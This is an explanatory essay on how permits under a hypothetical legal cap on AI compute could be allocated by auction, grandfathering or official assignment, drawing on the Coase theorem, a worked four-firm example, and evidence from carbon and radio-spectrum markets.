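# Auctions, Grandfathering and Administrative Assignment of Capped AI Compute

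## What a cap on AI compute is, and what has to be shared out

A cap on AI compute is a legal limit on the total computing power that the parties it covers may own or use for artificial intelligence in a given period. No government has yet imposed a general cap. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several limits on AI computing since 2023, mostly because they fear that AI systems will become dangerous faster than anyone learns to control them. If a cap is lower than the total amount firms want, someone has to decide how to divide the permitted compute among them.

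An authority would normally share out capped compute by issuing permits, each of which gives the holder the right to own or use a stated amount. It can sell the permits, give them to firms that already use compute, or have officials choose who receives them. Governments have assigned radio frequencies in all three ways, and the European Union has sold and given away rights to emit carbon dioxide. Nobody has auctioned or given away compute permits under a general cap, so any lesson drawn from radio or carbon is an inference.

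### Why an authority can count compute, and withhold it

"Compute" is short for computing power, the work that chips do when a company trains an AI model or runs it for users. It is one of the three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. The chips used for AI are specialised and expensive, and data centres hold thousands of them. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's performance relative to one Nvidia H100.

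Hardware is easier to control than datasets or algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute a good point of control. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a supplier can refuse them to a given user. Computing power is easy to measure and report. A handful of companies dominate several steps of the supply chain.

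That last property matters most in practice. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) names Nvidia and Huawei among the few firms that can design AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few that can make them. An authority that controls those firms' deliveries controls nearly all new supply. Existing chips are harder to control, but the same essay cites an estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of them. Most are in giant data centres, and the chip companies' customer records would help inspectors find the others. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, similarly report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that a country could declare. Both estimates come from people whose plan depends on the figures being high, but they fit the physical facts, since a building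 that draws as much power as a town is hard to hide.

Most proposals exclude ordinary consumer hardware, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. This exclusion might not be permanent. Under a fallback described in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments would put consumer chips under a tradable cap too, or require designs that cannot train AI, if production of those chips headed towards twice its current level.

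### Thresholds and totals

A law could limit the number of chips a firm owns. Inspectors can check this by counting, but an idle chip uses up as much of the cap as a busy one. The law could instead limit chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. This tracks firms' use of the hardware more closely, but it requires meters. Or the law could limit the number of arithmetic operations in a single training run, the computation that produces a model. These are usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took about 2×10²¹ FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2×10²⁵, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

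A limit on the size of a run is a threshold, c ≤ T, where c is the compute used in any one run and T is the legal maximum. It applies to each firm separately. Suppose T is 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 working at about 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, so a firm with 1,000 of them would take about a month to complete a run of that size. A firm with 100,000 could complete one every seven hours, all year round, without breaking the rule. Its runs would not reduce the compute its competitors were allowed to use, so a threshold alone leaves nothing to divide among firms.

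A cap on total compute instead requires x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ Q, where x₁ is the amount firm 1 uses, x₂ the amount firm 2 uses, and so on. If Q exceeds the total amount the firms want, the cap changes nothing and permits have no market value. If Q is smaller, every extra unit for one firm has to come from another, and permits acquire a price. Economists call this price a scarcity rent, because permits are valuable only when the cap makes them scarce. Allocating the permits therefore means deciding who gets this rent as well as who gets the compute.

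People use "compute cap" for both kinds of rule and for some others. Sastry and colleagues, for example, apply it to physical limits on how many chips can be networked together. From here on, "compute cap" means a limit on total compute.

### What the proposals provide for

A treaty draft from 2023 shows how easily caps and thresholds are confused. Its main provision was described as a global compute cap, but it sets thresholds for individual systems. States would ban any AI system that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, a twentieth of what went into GPT-4, and would regulate systems above 10²¹ FLOP. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit, because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. States would also report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware. These reports would give an authority the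 inventory it needs for a true cap, but the draft sets no limit on total hardware and so has no rule for dividing that total. Its only article on distribution concerns benefits, which states would cooperate "in good faith" to spread around the world.

A stricter design came two years later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and be monitored, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of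 chips at 2025 prices, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s, at the speed assumed above, would need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one, so a laboratory outside the monitored facilities could do very little that concerned the coalition. These rules limit the size of a run and where chips may be kept, but they would not by themselves make firms compete for a fixed quantity of compute. The approval process could still create scarcity. Officials must approve every medium-sized run and inspectors can monitor only so many sites, so at some point they will have more applicants than they can handle and will be rationing compute, even if nobody planned it.

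The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, includes a real cap on AI compute. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a race to build superintelligence ends in extinction or permanent rule by a few. *AI 2040* describes a recommended course, Plan A, rather than a forecast. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, make AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence does not arrive until 2040.

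*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes a proposal in which countries cap their total production of compute and of robots, and permits to build either are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded." The state pays the revenue to everyone as a Citizen's Dividend. Because each country has its own cap, governments would have to settle the national shares before any firm could bid.

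Plan A lets production grow fourfold each year. Growiec and colleagues cite a figure that the computing power going into frontier models already doubles every six months, which is also fourfold a year, so the cap would hardly constrain growth at today's pace. It is meant for an economy in which AI systems and robots build more AI systems and robots. By 2032 in the scenario, the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, demand far exceeds it, and a permit for a single robot costs around $200,000. If all 80 million robots needed a permit at that price, the permits would be worth $16 trillion, roughly half of current US GDP. Under free allocation, that sum would go to whoever received the permits.

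Rodriguez and Cox report the limit as a doubling each year instead of a quadrupling. The two figures may measure different things, because the scenario also has the whole economy growing by about 85 percent a year, and a doubling would be a natural ceiling on that growth.

Plan A therefore has a clear rule for the money. Growiec and colleagues treat the scheme as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that funds a basic income, and they point out that a small group still owns the machines. That concentration of ownership fits poorly with the plan's other aims. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez that a monopoly or oligopoly over AI would be terrible. He proposes slower progress and open research so that other companies and countries can catch up. Open research would spread knowledge, but it would not help a company that knows how to build a frontier model and loses every auction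 for the compute.

Plan A also gives officials a role beyond selling permits to the highest bidder. *Introducing Plan A* says that chip makers would deliver only to licensed customers and that the chips would go to licensed and audited data centres, so officials would have to issue those licences. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has almost no detail on the procedures that would bind governments when they permit or forbid a particular use of compute. If that is right, a firm could win permits at auction and still depend on an official's goodwill to use them.

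Other ideas include an academic proposal for cap-and-trade in AI and limits on the percentage of its compute that a lab may use for research. Plan A is the most developed scheme with a total amount of compute that someone must divide.

### Who holds the compute now

Any division of compute starts from the current distribution, which is very uneven. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) lists 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. It puts the American share at about 75 percent of the world total, which implies around 16 percent for China.

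The shares are probably more reliable than the totals. The same document expected US companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. A third of that money would buy about three million H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 each, which is three times the entire American stock in the count. The figures must leave out a lot of hardware, and an authority that wanted to base permits on past holdings would need a much better census.

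Companies rarely publish how many chips they own, so spending is a rough guide to who is accumulating them. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy put spending on compute clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion in one year, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Very few firms spend on that scale, most obviously Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

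The owner of a chip is often not the firm that uses it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of their capacity, and AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have trained many of their models on rented machines. If a cloud company owns 100,000 chips and rents 80,000 of them to a lab, a cap on ownership with permits based on past holdings would give the cloud company the permits for all 100,000. Under a cap on chip-hours with permits based on past use, the lab would have a claim to four-fifths of the permits. Grandfathering therefore favors different firms depending on whether the cap limits ownership or use, though that choice could look like a technical detail of measurement.

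### Three methods and two precedents

The first allocation is how the authority hands out permits before any trading. In an auction, firms bid money for permits and the authority awards them based on the bids. Under grandfathering, the authority gives firms free permits in proportion to their past use or holdings. Under administrative assignment, officials decide who gets permits by judging applications, working through a queue or using their own discretion. With any of these methods, the authority may then allow firms to resell permits to each other.

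Radio spectrum is the older precedent. Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so governments license the right to transmit. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission spent decades choosing among applicants at hearings, awarded many mobile-phone licences by lottery in the 1980s, and has held auctions since 1994. Like AI developers, the licensees in a given market are few and compete directly, so a phone company that buys a block of spectrum also keeps it from a rival.

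The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, resembles a compute cap more closely in form. The EU sets a total for the greenhouse gases that power stations, factories, airlines and ships may emit, and lowers it over time. Firms must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit, and can trade allowances with each other. At first governments gave nearly all allowances away, largely on the basis of past emissions. Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy theirs, while much of heavy industry still gets a free share. The system covers thousands of sites in many industries, and a cement works has little to gain from stopping a power station's emissions. The system is therefore good evidence of how free allocation affects profits and lobbying, but weaker evidence of whether a few rivals would use permits to shut each other out.

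### Four firms and 120 permits

An invented example lets us compare the methods on equal terms. An authority issues 120 permits a year, each for the same amount of compute, and four firms want them: an incumbent AI lab, a rich conglomerate, an entrant and a politically connected applicant. Each firm puts its first permit to its best use and each further one to a slightly worse use, so each permit is worth $1 million less to the firm than the one before.

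| Firm | Value of its q-th permit ($ million) | Units held before the cap | Value of the last unit held ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent lab | 120 − q | 90 | 30 |
| Rich conglomerate | 100 − q | 90 | 10 |
| Entrant | 80 − q | 20 | 60 |
| Politically connected applicant | 40 − q | 0 | none held |

The first permit is worth $119 million to the incumbent and $39 million to the connected applicant. A firm's earnings from n permits are the sum of their values, a×n − n(n+1)/2, where a is the first term in the firm's formula. Before the cap, the incumbent earns 120×90 − 90×91/2, or $6,705 million, from its 90 units. The conglomerate earns $4,905 million from its 90 and the entrant earns $1,390 million from its 20, for a total of $13 billion.

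The firms held 200 units between them before the cap, so the authority has to take away 40 percent of what they were using. The old distribution was also wasteful, because the conglomerate's ninetieth unit earned it $10 million, while a twenty-first unit would have earned the entrant $59 million. In a frictionless market, the conglomerate would have sold some of its units. Real AI chips can stay with firms that earn less from them, because firms order years ahead, sign long supply contracts and borrow on very different terms.

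The values in the table are profits from using compute. They exclude any harm or benefit to the public, and they exclude foreclosure value, which is what a firm would pay for a permit purely to keep it from a rival. They also do not depend on wealth. The conglomerate has more cash than the entrant, but at every step its use for compute is less profitable than the incumbent's. The connected applicant has friends in government, but its uses are the least profitable of all.

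## Does the first allocation matter if permits can be traded?

In the example of the four firms, the politically connected applicant can earn at most $39 million from a permit, while an entrant with ten permits would earn $69 million from an eleventh. If officials give the connected applicant a permit and the law allows resale, both firms gain from a sale at any price between those amounts, and the entrant ends up with the compute. Economists have generalised this reasoning into the independence property, under which trading leads to the same final use of permits whatever the first allocation, provided certain conditions are met. If the property holds for compute, the choice between an auction, grandfathering and administrative assignment determines who gets the money but not which firms do the computing.

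### Straying cattle and tradable permits

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, considered a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a neighbour's land and destroys crops. Suppose one more steer would earn the cattle-raiser $200 and destroy $300 of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, adding the steer would lose money, so the cattle-raiser doesn't add it. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer can pay the cattle-raiser $250 not to add the steer, and both gain. The herd is the same size under either law, but the farmer is $250 poorer under the second. Coase's reasoning assumes that the pricing system costs nothing to operate. He had used similar reasoning a year earlier in an article about radio frequencies.

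Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs*, extended the result to permits by proving that a competitive permit market can reach a pollution target at the lowest total cost from any starting distribution. Hahn and Stavins, in *Why Cap-and-Trade Should (and Does) Have Appeal to Politicians*, named this the independence property and stressed its political use. A legislature could set the cap and then give permits to whichever interests it needed to win over, without raising the cost of meeting the cap.

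Suppose a firm receives A permits free, uses x permits, and earns V(x) from using them. If the market price of a permit is p, the firm's profit is V(x) + p(A − x). The last term is income from selling spare permits or, when A is smaller than x, the cost of buying more. Using one more permit costs the firm p whether it buys the permit or gives up the chance to sell one it already holds. So the firm keeps adding compute until the next permit would earn less than p. The free permits add a fixed sum, pA, to the firm's profit but don't change its most profitable choice of x.

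Every firm reasons like this, so total demand at any given price is the same however the authority splits the permits. The cap fixes supply, so the split doesn't change the permit price or how much compute each firm ends up using.

This argument assumes that firms can trade without fees or delays, that each is too small to move p by its own trading, and that buyers and sellers find the trades that benefit both, even though neither can see the other's accounts. A also has to stay fixed whatever the firm does, or the firm will change its behaviour to get a larger A. Finally, the argument assumes that firms can raise the money for any purchase worth making, and that nobody buys a permit just to keep it from a rival.

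### The same compute, a different $7.2 billion

When all these conditions hold, each of the four firms ends up with the same number of permits under every method. At a price of $60 million, the incumbent lab wants 60 permits, because its sixtieth is worth exactly $60 million and the next is worth less. The conglomerate wants 40, the entrant 20 and the connected applicant none, which adds up to the 120 permits available.

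An auction that sells every permit at this price reaches that allocation directly. Under grandfathering, the authority cuts everyone's past holdings by 40 percent, which leaves the incumbent with 54 permits, the conglomerate with 54, the entrant with 12 and the connected applicant with none. The conglomerate then sells six permits to the incumbent and eight to the entrant. If officials instead assign 50 permits to the incumbent, 40 to the conglomerate, 10 to the entrant and 20 to the connected applicant, the connected applicant runs no chips and sells ten permits each to the incumbent and the entrant.

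The firms earn $9.94 billion from the compute in all three cases. The permits are worth 120 × $60 million, or $7.2 billion, and the first allocation determines who receives that scarcity rent.

| Gain after trading ($ million) | Auction | Grandfathering | Official split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent lab | 1,770 | 5,010 | 4,770 |
| Rich conglomerate | 780 | 4,020 | 3,180 |
| Entrant | 190 | 910 | 790 |
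| Politically connected applicant | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| State | 7,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9,940 | 9,940 | 9,940 |

The entrant in the table uses 20 units of compute both before and after the cap, but under an auction it pays $1,200 million for them and its profit drops from $1,390 million to $190 million. The first allocation can therefore greatly change who prospers even when it doesn't affect how much compute each firm uses.

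If the authority bans resale, the first allocation is also the final one. The official split then produces $9,240 million, which is $700 million less than the best use of the permits. The connected applicant earns $590 million from 20 permits that would have earned the incumbent and the entrant $1,290 million. Grandfathering without resale loses only $148 million, because past holdings bear some relation to what compute is worth to each firm.

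### A model of AI companies with the same property

The result also appears, without the name, in a recent proposal for AI. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want tradable allowances for inference, the running of finished models for users, as a way to save energy and give smaller companies something to sell. In their model a company that uses x units of computation has an error rate proportional to 1/xᵏ, where k measures how fast extra computation improves the results. Each unit costs a to run. Without a cap, the company's best choice is

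x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

With allowances that trade at price b, the best choice becomes

x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)).

The free allocation, F, does not appear in this formula. It affects only how many allowances the company sells, F − x*, or buys if that number is negative. If k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, the company would use 10 units without a cap and 5 with one. It would use those 5 units whether it received 10 free allowances and sold 5 or received 2 and bought 3.

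Bornstein and Bedi present the formula as proof that trading reduces computation, but the reduction comes from b, which their model takes as given. The model does not require the companies' total use to equal the total number of allowances. Adding that requirement is easy when companies are small. Ten identical companies that share 50 units, for example, must each use five, so b has to be 0.03 however the authority divides the units. It is much harder when one company holds 40 of the 50 units and notices that it can push b up. The proof also treats F as fixed, while their proposal would base it on how much computation each company uses.

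### What could break the argument

The first allocation can affect who computes when trading is costly. Suppose lawyers, brokers and official approvals add $6 million to the cost of buying a permit. Under grandfathering, some trades are no longer worthwhile, so the conglomerate sells 10 permits instead of 14, and final use is 58, 44 and 18. Under the official split, the connected applicant still sells all 20, because selling a permit earns it more than using one would, even at the reduced price of $54 million. Final use is still 60, 40 and 20. The official split therefore leads to the better outcome, although it looked worse before trading. If the added cost were above $21 million per permit, no permits would change hands under grandfathering.

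*Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* (Fowlie and Perloff, 2008) traces how economists refined this point. Stavins found in 1995 that a firm's pollution can depend on its first allocation if the cost of trading one more permit changes with the number traded. Montero added in 1997 that this can happen even if the cost per permit is constant, when firms are unsure whether the regulator will approve their trades. In 2008 an American appeals court struck down what would have been the country's largest permit programme, and its judges doubted that trading costs would be low enough to make the first allocation irrelevant.

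*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn 1984) analyses a market with one firm large enough to move the price and many that are not. The large firm uses the efficient number of permits only if its first allocation equals that number. If it starts with more, it sells too few to keep the price high, and if it starts with fewer, it buys too few to keep the price low.

In the running example, the damage depends heavily on the initial allocation. Under grandfathering, the conglomerate is the only seller. If it exploits this position while the others take the price as given, it sells 10 permits at $62 million each instead of 14 at $60 million. It gains $10 million and the total value of the compute falls by $12 million, a small loss in a market worth billions. If the incumbent lab instead receives all 120 permits, it sells only 46, at $67 million each, and keeps 74. The conglomerate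 gets 33 and the entrant 13, compared with 40 and 20 in a competitive market. The total value falls by $147 million, about as much as under grandfathering with no resale.

Each firm knows privately what a permit is worth to it, so a buyer has a reason to understate that value and a seller has a reason to overstate it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every beneficial trade without an outside subsidy. In their best-known case, each side's value is equally likely to be anything between, say, zero and $100 million. Under the best possible procedure, the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25 million, and they lose about 16 percent of the available gains. A permit that starts with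 the firm that values it most avoids this loss because it doesn't need to be traded. The loss also shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join the market.

*Allocations that follow behaviour.* A rule might give a firm extra free permits next year, worth $15 million, for each permit it uses this year. If all firms qualify, the price rises from $60 million to $75 million, and the incumbent, conglomerate and entrant still use 60, 40 and 20 permits. If only the incumbent and the conglomerate qualify, the price rises to $70 million and the three firms use 65, 45 and 10. The rule then halves the entrant's compute, even without trading costs or market power, because the firms qualify on unequal terms.

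A permit market can also fail because other rules decide who may use what. The EU plans to open a second carbon market in 2028, for fuels used in buildings and road transport, while keeping national emissions budgets and technology requirements for the same emissions. *Market Creation Without Market Authority* (Abrell and Rausch, 2026) uses a model of the European economy to estimate the cost of this overlap. Real trading between countries and lifting the technology requirements would together cut the cost of meeting the targets by 25.5 percent, or €1.33 trillion, between 2028 and 2048. About three-quarters of the saving comes from lifting the requirements. These figures are simulated and leave out any benefits of the national rules, but the mechanism would apply to compute. For example, Plan A's licences for chip buyers and data centres could keep a permit from the firm that values it most.

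### Evidence from Los Angeles

Firms that receive more permits usually pollute more, but this proves little because regulators tend to give more permits to firms they expect to pollute more. To test the independence property, researchers need permit allocations to vary for reasons unrelated to the firm.

Southern California's air-quality agency started a market called RECLAIM in 1994 to reduce nitrogen oxides from 392 factories, power stations and other facilities. It gave the permits away, mainly based on each plant's past fuel use and how much it could cut emissions. The agency worried that the price would jump if all firms settled their accounts at the same time each year, so it randomly assigned facilities to yearly cycles starting in either January or July. Allocations shrank at the start of each new cycle, so July facilities had about 13 percent more permits than otherwise similar January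 facilities during the first half of every calendar year.

Fowlie and Perloff (2004) at first concluded in *The Effect of Pollution Permit Allocations on Firm-Level Emissions* that allocations influenced emissions in this market, especially at firms with high trading costs. Their 2008 paper shows how a simple comparison could lead to that conclusion. Across 360 facilities, those with 10 percent more permits had 4 to 5 percent more emissions. When Fowlie and Perloff used only the differences created by the random assignment, they could not detect an effect. They published the 2008 paper as an article in 2013, under the same title.

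The test is clever but weak. J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States* cautions that the estimates are too imprecise to rule out sizeable effects. When Fowlie and Perloff repeated the analysis with yearly data, the margin of error was so wide that 10 percent more permits could have raised emissions by 17 percent or lowered them by 26 percent. The random assignment also changed only the timing of permits. A July facility received the same total over the life of the programme as an identical January facility and could use permits from either cycle. The study therefore found that firms did not adjust their pollution in response to a difference of a few months. Fowlie and Perloff acknowledge that they cannot say whether a firm's long-run allocation affected its long-run choices, or whether uneven allocations helped any firm exercise market power.

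Some firms in RECLAIM had market power. Fowlie and Perloff cite strong evidence from Kolstad and Wolak that some electricity generators used their permit purchases to push up Californian power prices during the 2000–2001 crisis. Permit prices also rose sharply, and the agency removed generators from the market. Fowlie and Perloff therefore excluded the 27 generators from their main analysis, but including them did not change the result.

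Ordinary trading costs were modest by comparison. Brokers in the early years charged $150 per trade plus 3.5 percent of its value, and participants later put total fees at 1 to 3 percent. Even so, 12 percent of facilities had never traded by 2003.

### Evidence from European power plants

The EU made a larger change in 2013, when most power companies stopped receiving free allowances for the electricity they generated. Ten countries with lower incomes or weak grid connections could keep giving some away, and eight did. Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, compared emissions in the two groups of countries before and after the change. If the independence property holds, losing free allowances should cost a company money but not change its emissions.

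The data cover 385 companies from 2009 to 2017, 304 of them in countries that switched to auctions. In the raw comparison, emissions fell by roughly 9 to 13 percent more for companies in those countries. But the two groups differed from the start, and when Zaklan matched each company with a similar one from the other group, the estimated difference shrank to about 5 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. The larger companies bought allowances to replace the free ones they had lost. In slides from 2021 with the same title, Zaklan estimated that each bought about 810,000 more a year on average.

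The smallest quarter of companies seemed to behave differently, cutting their emissions by about 17 percent. Zaklan suggests they may have found trading too costly or treated free allowances differently from ones they had to buy. These companies produce less than 1 percent of the sector's emissions, so the property still holds well enough for the sector as a whole.

Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, reran the analysis and found no errors in the code. But the result for small companies loses statistical significance if "small" means the bottom 20 or 30 percent instead of the bottom 25. They also argue that the calculations should allow for companies in the same country sharing the same shocks. This makes the estimates so imprecise that we can conclude only that the data do not contradict the independence property.

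Only about a fifth of companies in the auction countries received no free allowances after 2012, because companies that also produce heat kept a share. When Coiffard and colleagues sorted companies by the allowances they actually received, those that lost the most usually emitted more than the others. They had no explanation for this. The way they measured losses may account for part of it, because some of their tests count a company as a loser if free allowances cover little of its emissions, so a company can become a loser by emitting more. But one test that used only the fall in allowances gave a result in the same direction, so measurement may not explain all of it.

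Hahn and Stavins reviewed a wider set of permit markets in a 2011 article and found support for the property in some but not in others. Together, the studies give reasonable grounds to think that large firms in a busy market will buy the permits they need when they stop receiving free ones, but they are too imprecise to show that the first allocation has no effect.

### A market of a few AI labs

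Some of the conditions would be easier to meet for compute than for carbon. A broker's fee of 3 percent on a $60 million permit is $1.8 million, far too little to stop most worthwhile trades. Labs can rent chips, so permits could also change hands without anyone moving hardware. Official approval is a more likely obstacle. If each transfer needs a security review that takes months, a lab may not get the compute when it wants it. A small entrant would also have to spread its legal costs over fewer permits, much like Europe's small power producers.

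The authority could stop labs from influencing their allocations by basing free permits on holdings at a date before anyone knew a cap was coming, but this is difficult to sustain if the cap grows quickly. Under Plan A's fourfold annual growth, the authority would have to issue three new permits each year for every existing one. If it gave them away according to shares from a single past year, the largest companies from that year would keep receiving most of the new compute even if they had since collapsed. If it updated the shares, labs would have a reason to use more compute now to receive more later.

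Price-taking is the condition a compute market would be least likely to meet, because any of the few big buyers of AI chips could move the price by holding back permits. The generators in California did this in a market with hundreds of participants. Private information would add to the problem, because labs guard their plans closely and a large bid for permits could reveal that a big training run is coming. An exchange with anonymous orders would help a little, but with only four or five serious buyers, the others could often guess who was bidding.

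Resale would still correct the most obvious mistakes. A well-connected company with no good use for compute would have good reason to sell, since an offer of $60 million for permits worth $39 million to it leaves plenty of room for fees and bad bargaining. Trades between close competitors are less certain. A factory in Los Angeles that ran short of permits had hundreds of possible sellers, while an AI lab in the same position might have only two or three, and it would be competing with them for customers.

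## How auctions of licences and allowances work

The initial allocation of permits matters more if a few rival labs would be reluctant to trade them. In an auction, firms show how much they value permits by bidding for them, so officials don't have to guess who would use them best. Dozens of governments now auction radio frequencies, though American regulators took 35 years to adopt the idea after Coase proposed it. The EU auctions more than half of its carbon allowances.

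### From a student's note to an Act of Congress

Leo Herzel, a law student in Chicago, suggested in 1951 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) "lease channels for a stated period to the highest bidder" (Medema 2021). At the time, the FCC gave licences away after hearings. The Supreme Court had accepted the FCC's reasoning that usable frequencies were limited, so the government had to control who used them.

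Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, took up Herzel's idea and argued that prices could ration frequencies as they already ration land, labour and capital, which are also limited. The government has to define what a licence allows, or stations will interfere with each other. Who gets the licence is a separate question, and bidding can settle it. Radio stations were already sold with their licences, so buyers were paying a market price for the right to broadcast, but to the first holder instead of the public.

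*Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009) describes the hostile response to Coase's proposal for a market in spectrum. When Coase testified at the FCC, a commissioner's first question was "is this all a big joke?" The RAND Corporation commissioned a detailed plan for a spectrum market in 1962, then suppressed it after a warning about the politics. Some experts thought radio signals were too unpredictable for anyone to define a saleable right. Others expected the highest bidders to neglect local news and education, although the government could have required both in the licences and accepted lower bids.

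Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, objected that market allocation depends on nearly perfect competition. The objection applies directly to AI, because AI companies certainly don't have nearly perfect competition. Coase answered that allocation by officials also costs money and puts resources in the wrong hands, and may encourage monopoly. A flawed market is therefore a reason to reject auctions only if officials would do better.

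Congress finally allowed auctions in the 1993 budget, after the lotteries of the 1980s had visibly handed billions of dollars to lucky applicants. On 25 July 1994 the FCC began auctioning ten paging licences, which sold for $617 million. Mobile phones soon displaced pagers and the licences never paid off, but the government kept the money. In March 1995, a sale of 99 mobile-phone licences raised $7 billion. Hazlett and colleagues count 73 American auctions by the end of 2008, which sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion.

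### Many rounds, for licences that differ

A phone company may want a spectrum licence for New York more if it also has one for New Jersey. If the FCC sold the New York licence first, the company would have to bid for it while guessing what New Jersey would cost later. The simultaneous multiple-round auction, which economists including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson helped design for the 1994 sales, removes much of this guesswork.

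Before the auction starts, each company pays a deposit, which limits how much it can bid for. In each round, companies bid on whichever licences they like, and afterwards everyone sees the highest bid on each. In the next round, a rival must beat that bid by a set margin, often 5 or 10 percent. A company that stops bidding loses some of its right to bid later, so companies can't simply wait until the end to bid. A company that finds the New York licence too expensive can bid on Boston instead. When a round passes without a new bid on any licence, the whole auction closes and the highest bidder on each licence pays what it bid.

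The format can hurt a buyer that needs a complete set. Suppose an authority sells the right to run AI chips in two neighbouring data halls, A and B. A lab would earn $100 million from both but only $20 million from either one alone, because its training run needs both halls. One rival would pay up to $45 million for A and another up to $65 million for B, but the lab doesn't know these limits. It wins A for $45 million and would lose $25 million if it gave up on B. So it keeps bidding, wins B for $65 million and loses $10 million overall.

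Economists call this the exposure problem. A lab that anticipates it may stop bidding at $20 million per hall, even when it would make the best use of both. In a combinatorial auction, the lab could bid $100 million for the pair and win either both halls or neither, and the auctioneer would choose the set of bids with the highest total. Here the two rivals would win because their bids total $110 million. The drawback is complexity, since bidders for 20 halls could choose from more than a million packages.

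### One sealed bid, for identical allowances

Carbon allowances are all the same, so the EU can use a simpler auction. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2830* (2023) prescribes a single round of sealed bids, each naming a quantity and a price. Starting with the highest bid, the auction platform adds up the quantities until they reach the amount on sale. The price at which that happens is the clearing price, and all winners pay it, even if they bid more. If several bids tie at the clearing price, the platform chooses among them at random, which makes it riskier for bidders to agree on a price beforehand.

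In the earlier example with four firms and 120 permits, suppose each firm bids in lots of 20. For each permit in a lot, it offers what the last permit in that lot is worth to it.

| Bid per permit ($ million) | Incumbent lab | Rich conglomerate | Entrant | Connected applicant | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| **60** | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | **120** |
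| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 260 |

The total reaches 120 at $60 million, so the auction arrives directly at the division that frictionless trading would produce.

The incumbent can increase its profit by asking for fewer permits, a tactic known as demand reduction. If it asks for only 44 and the others bid honestly, the price drops to $52 million and the incumbent's profit rises from $1,770 million to $2,002 million. The state loses $960 million, and the compute earns $192 million less in total because some permits go to firms with less profitable uses for them. The entrant benefits, getting 28 permits instead of 20.

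The tactic works poorly in Europe because allowances also trade in a huge market outside the auctions. If an auction cleared far below the market price, a bank could buy there and resell at once. The EU also sets a secret minimum based on the market price and cancels any auction that doesn't reach it. A compute authority would at first have no market price on which to base a minimum. The EU has the same problem with its new market for heating and road fuels, and will start those auctions without a market-based minimum. An authority with four big bidders would be wiser to announce a fixed minimum.

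### Which format suits compute

If a permit covers one H100-equivalent wherever the chip is, all permits are interchangeable and the carbon format is the natural choice. It is quick and doesn't show labs how their rivals are bidding. But it assumes that firms can use part of what they ask for, and a lab that needs 50 permits for a training run may get little use from 35. The authority could accept all-or-nothing bids, or the lab could buy the other 15 from permit holders or at the next auction.

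The EU auctions carbon allowances at least weekly, partly so that less is at stake in each auction. Auctioning compute permits that often might backfire. If four labs bid against each other every week, they could learn to compete less and to use the next sale to punish any lab that bid aggressively. Larger auctions every few months would make such collusion harder, as would admitting banks and brokers, if the government were willing to let them hold permits.

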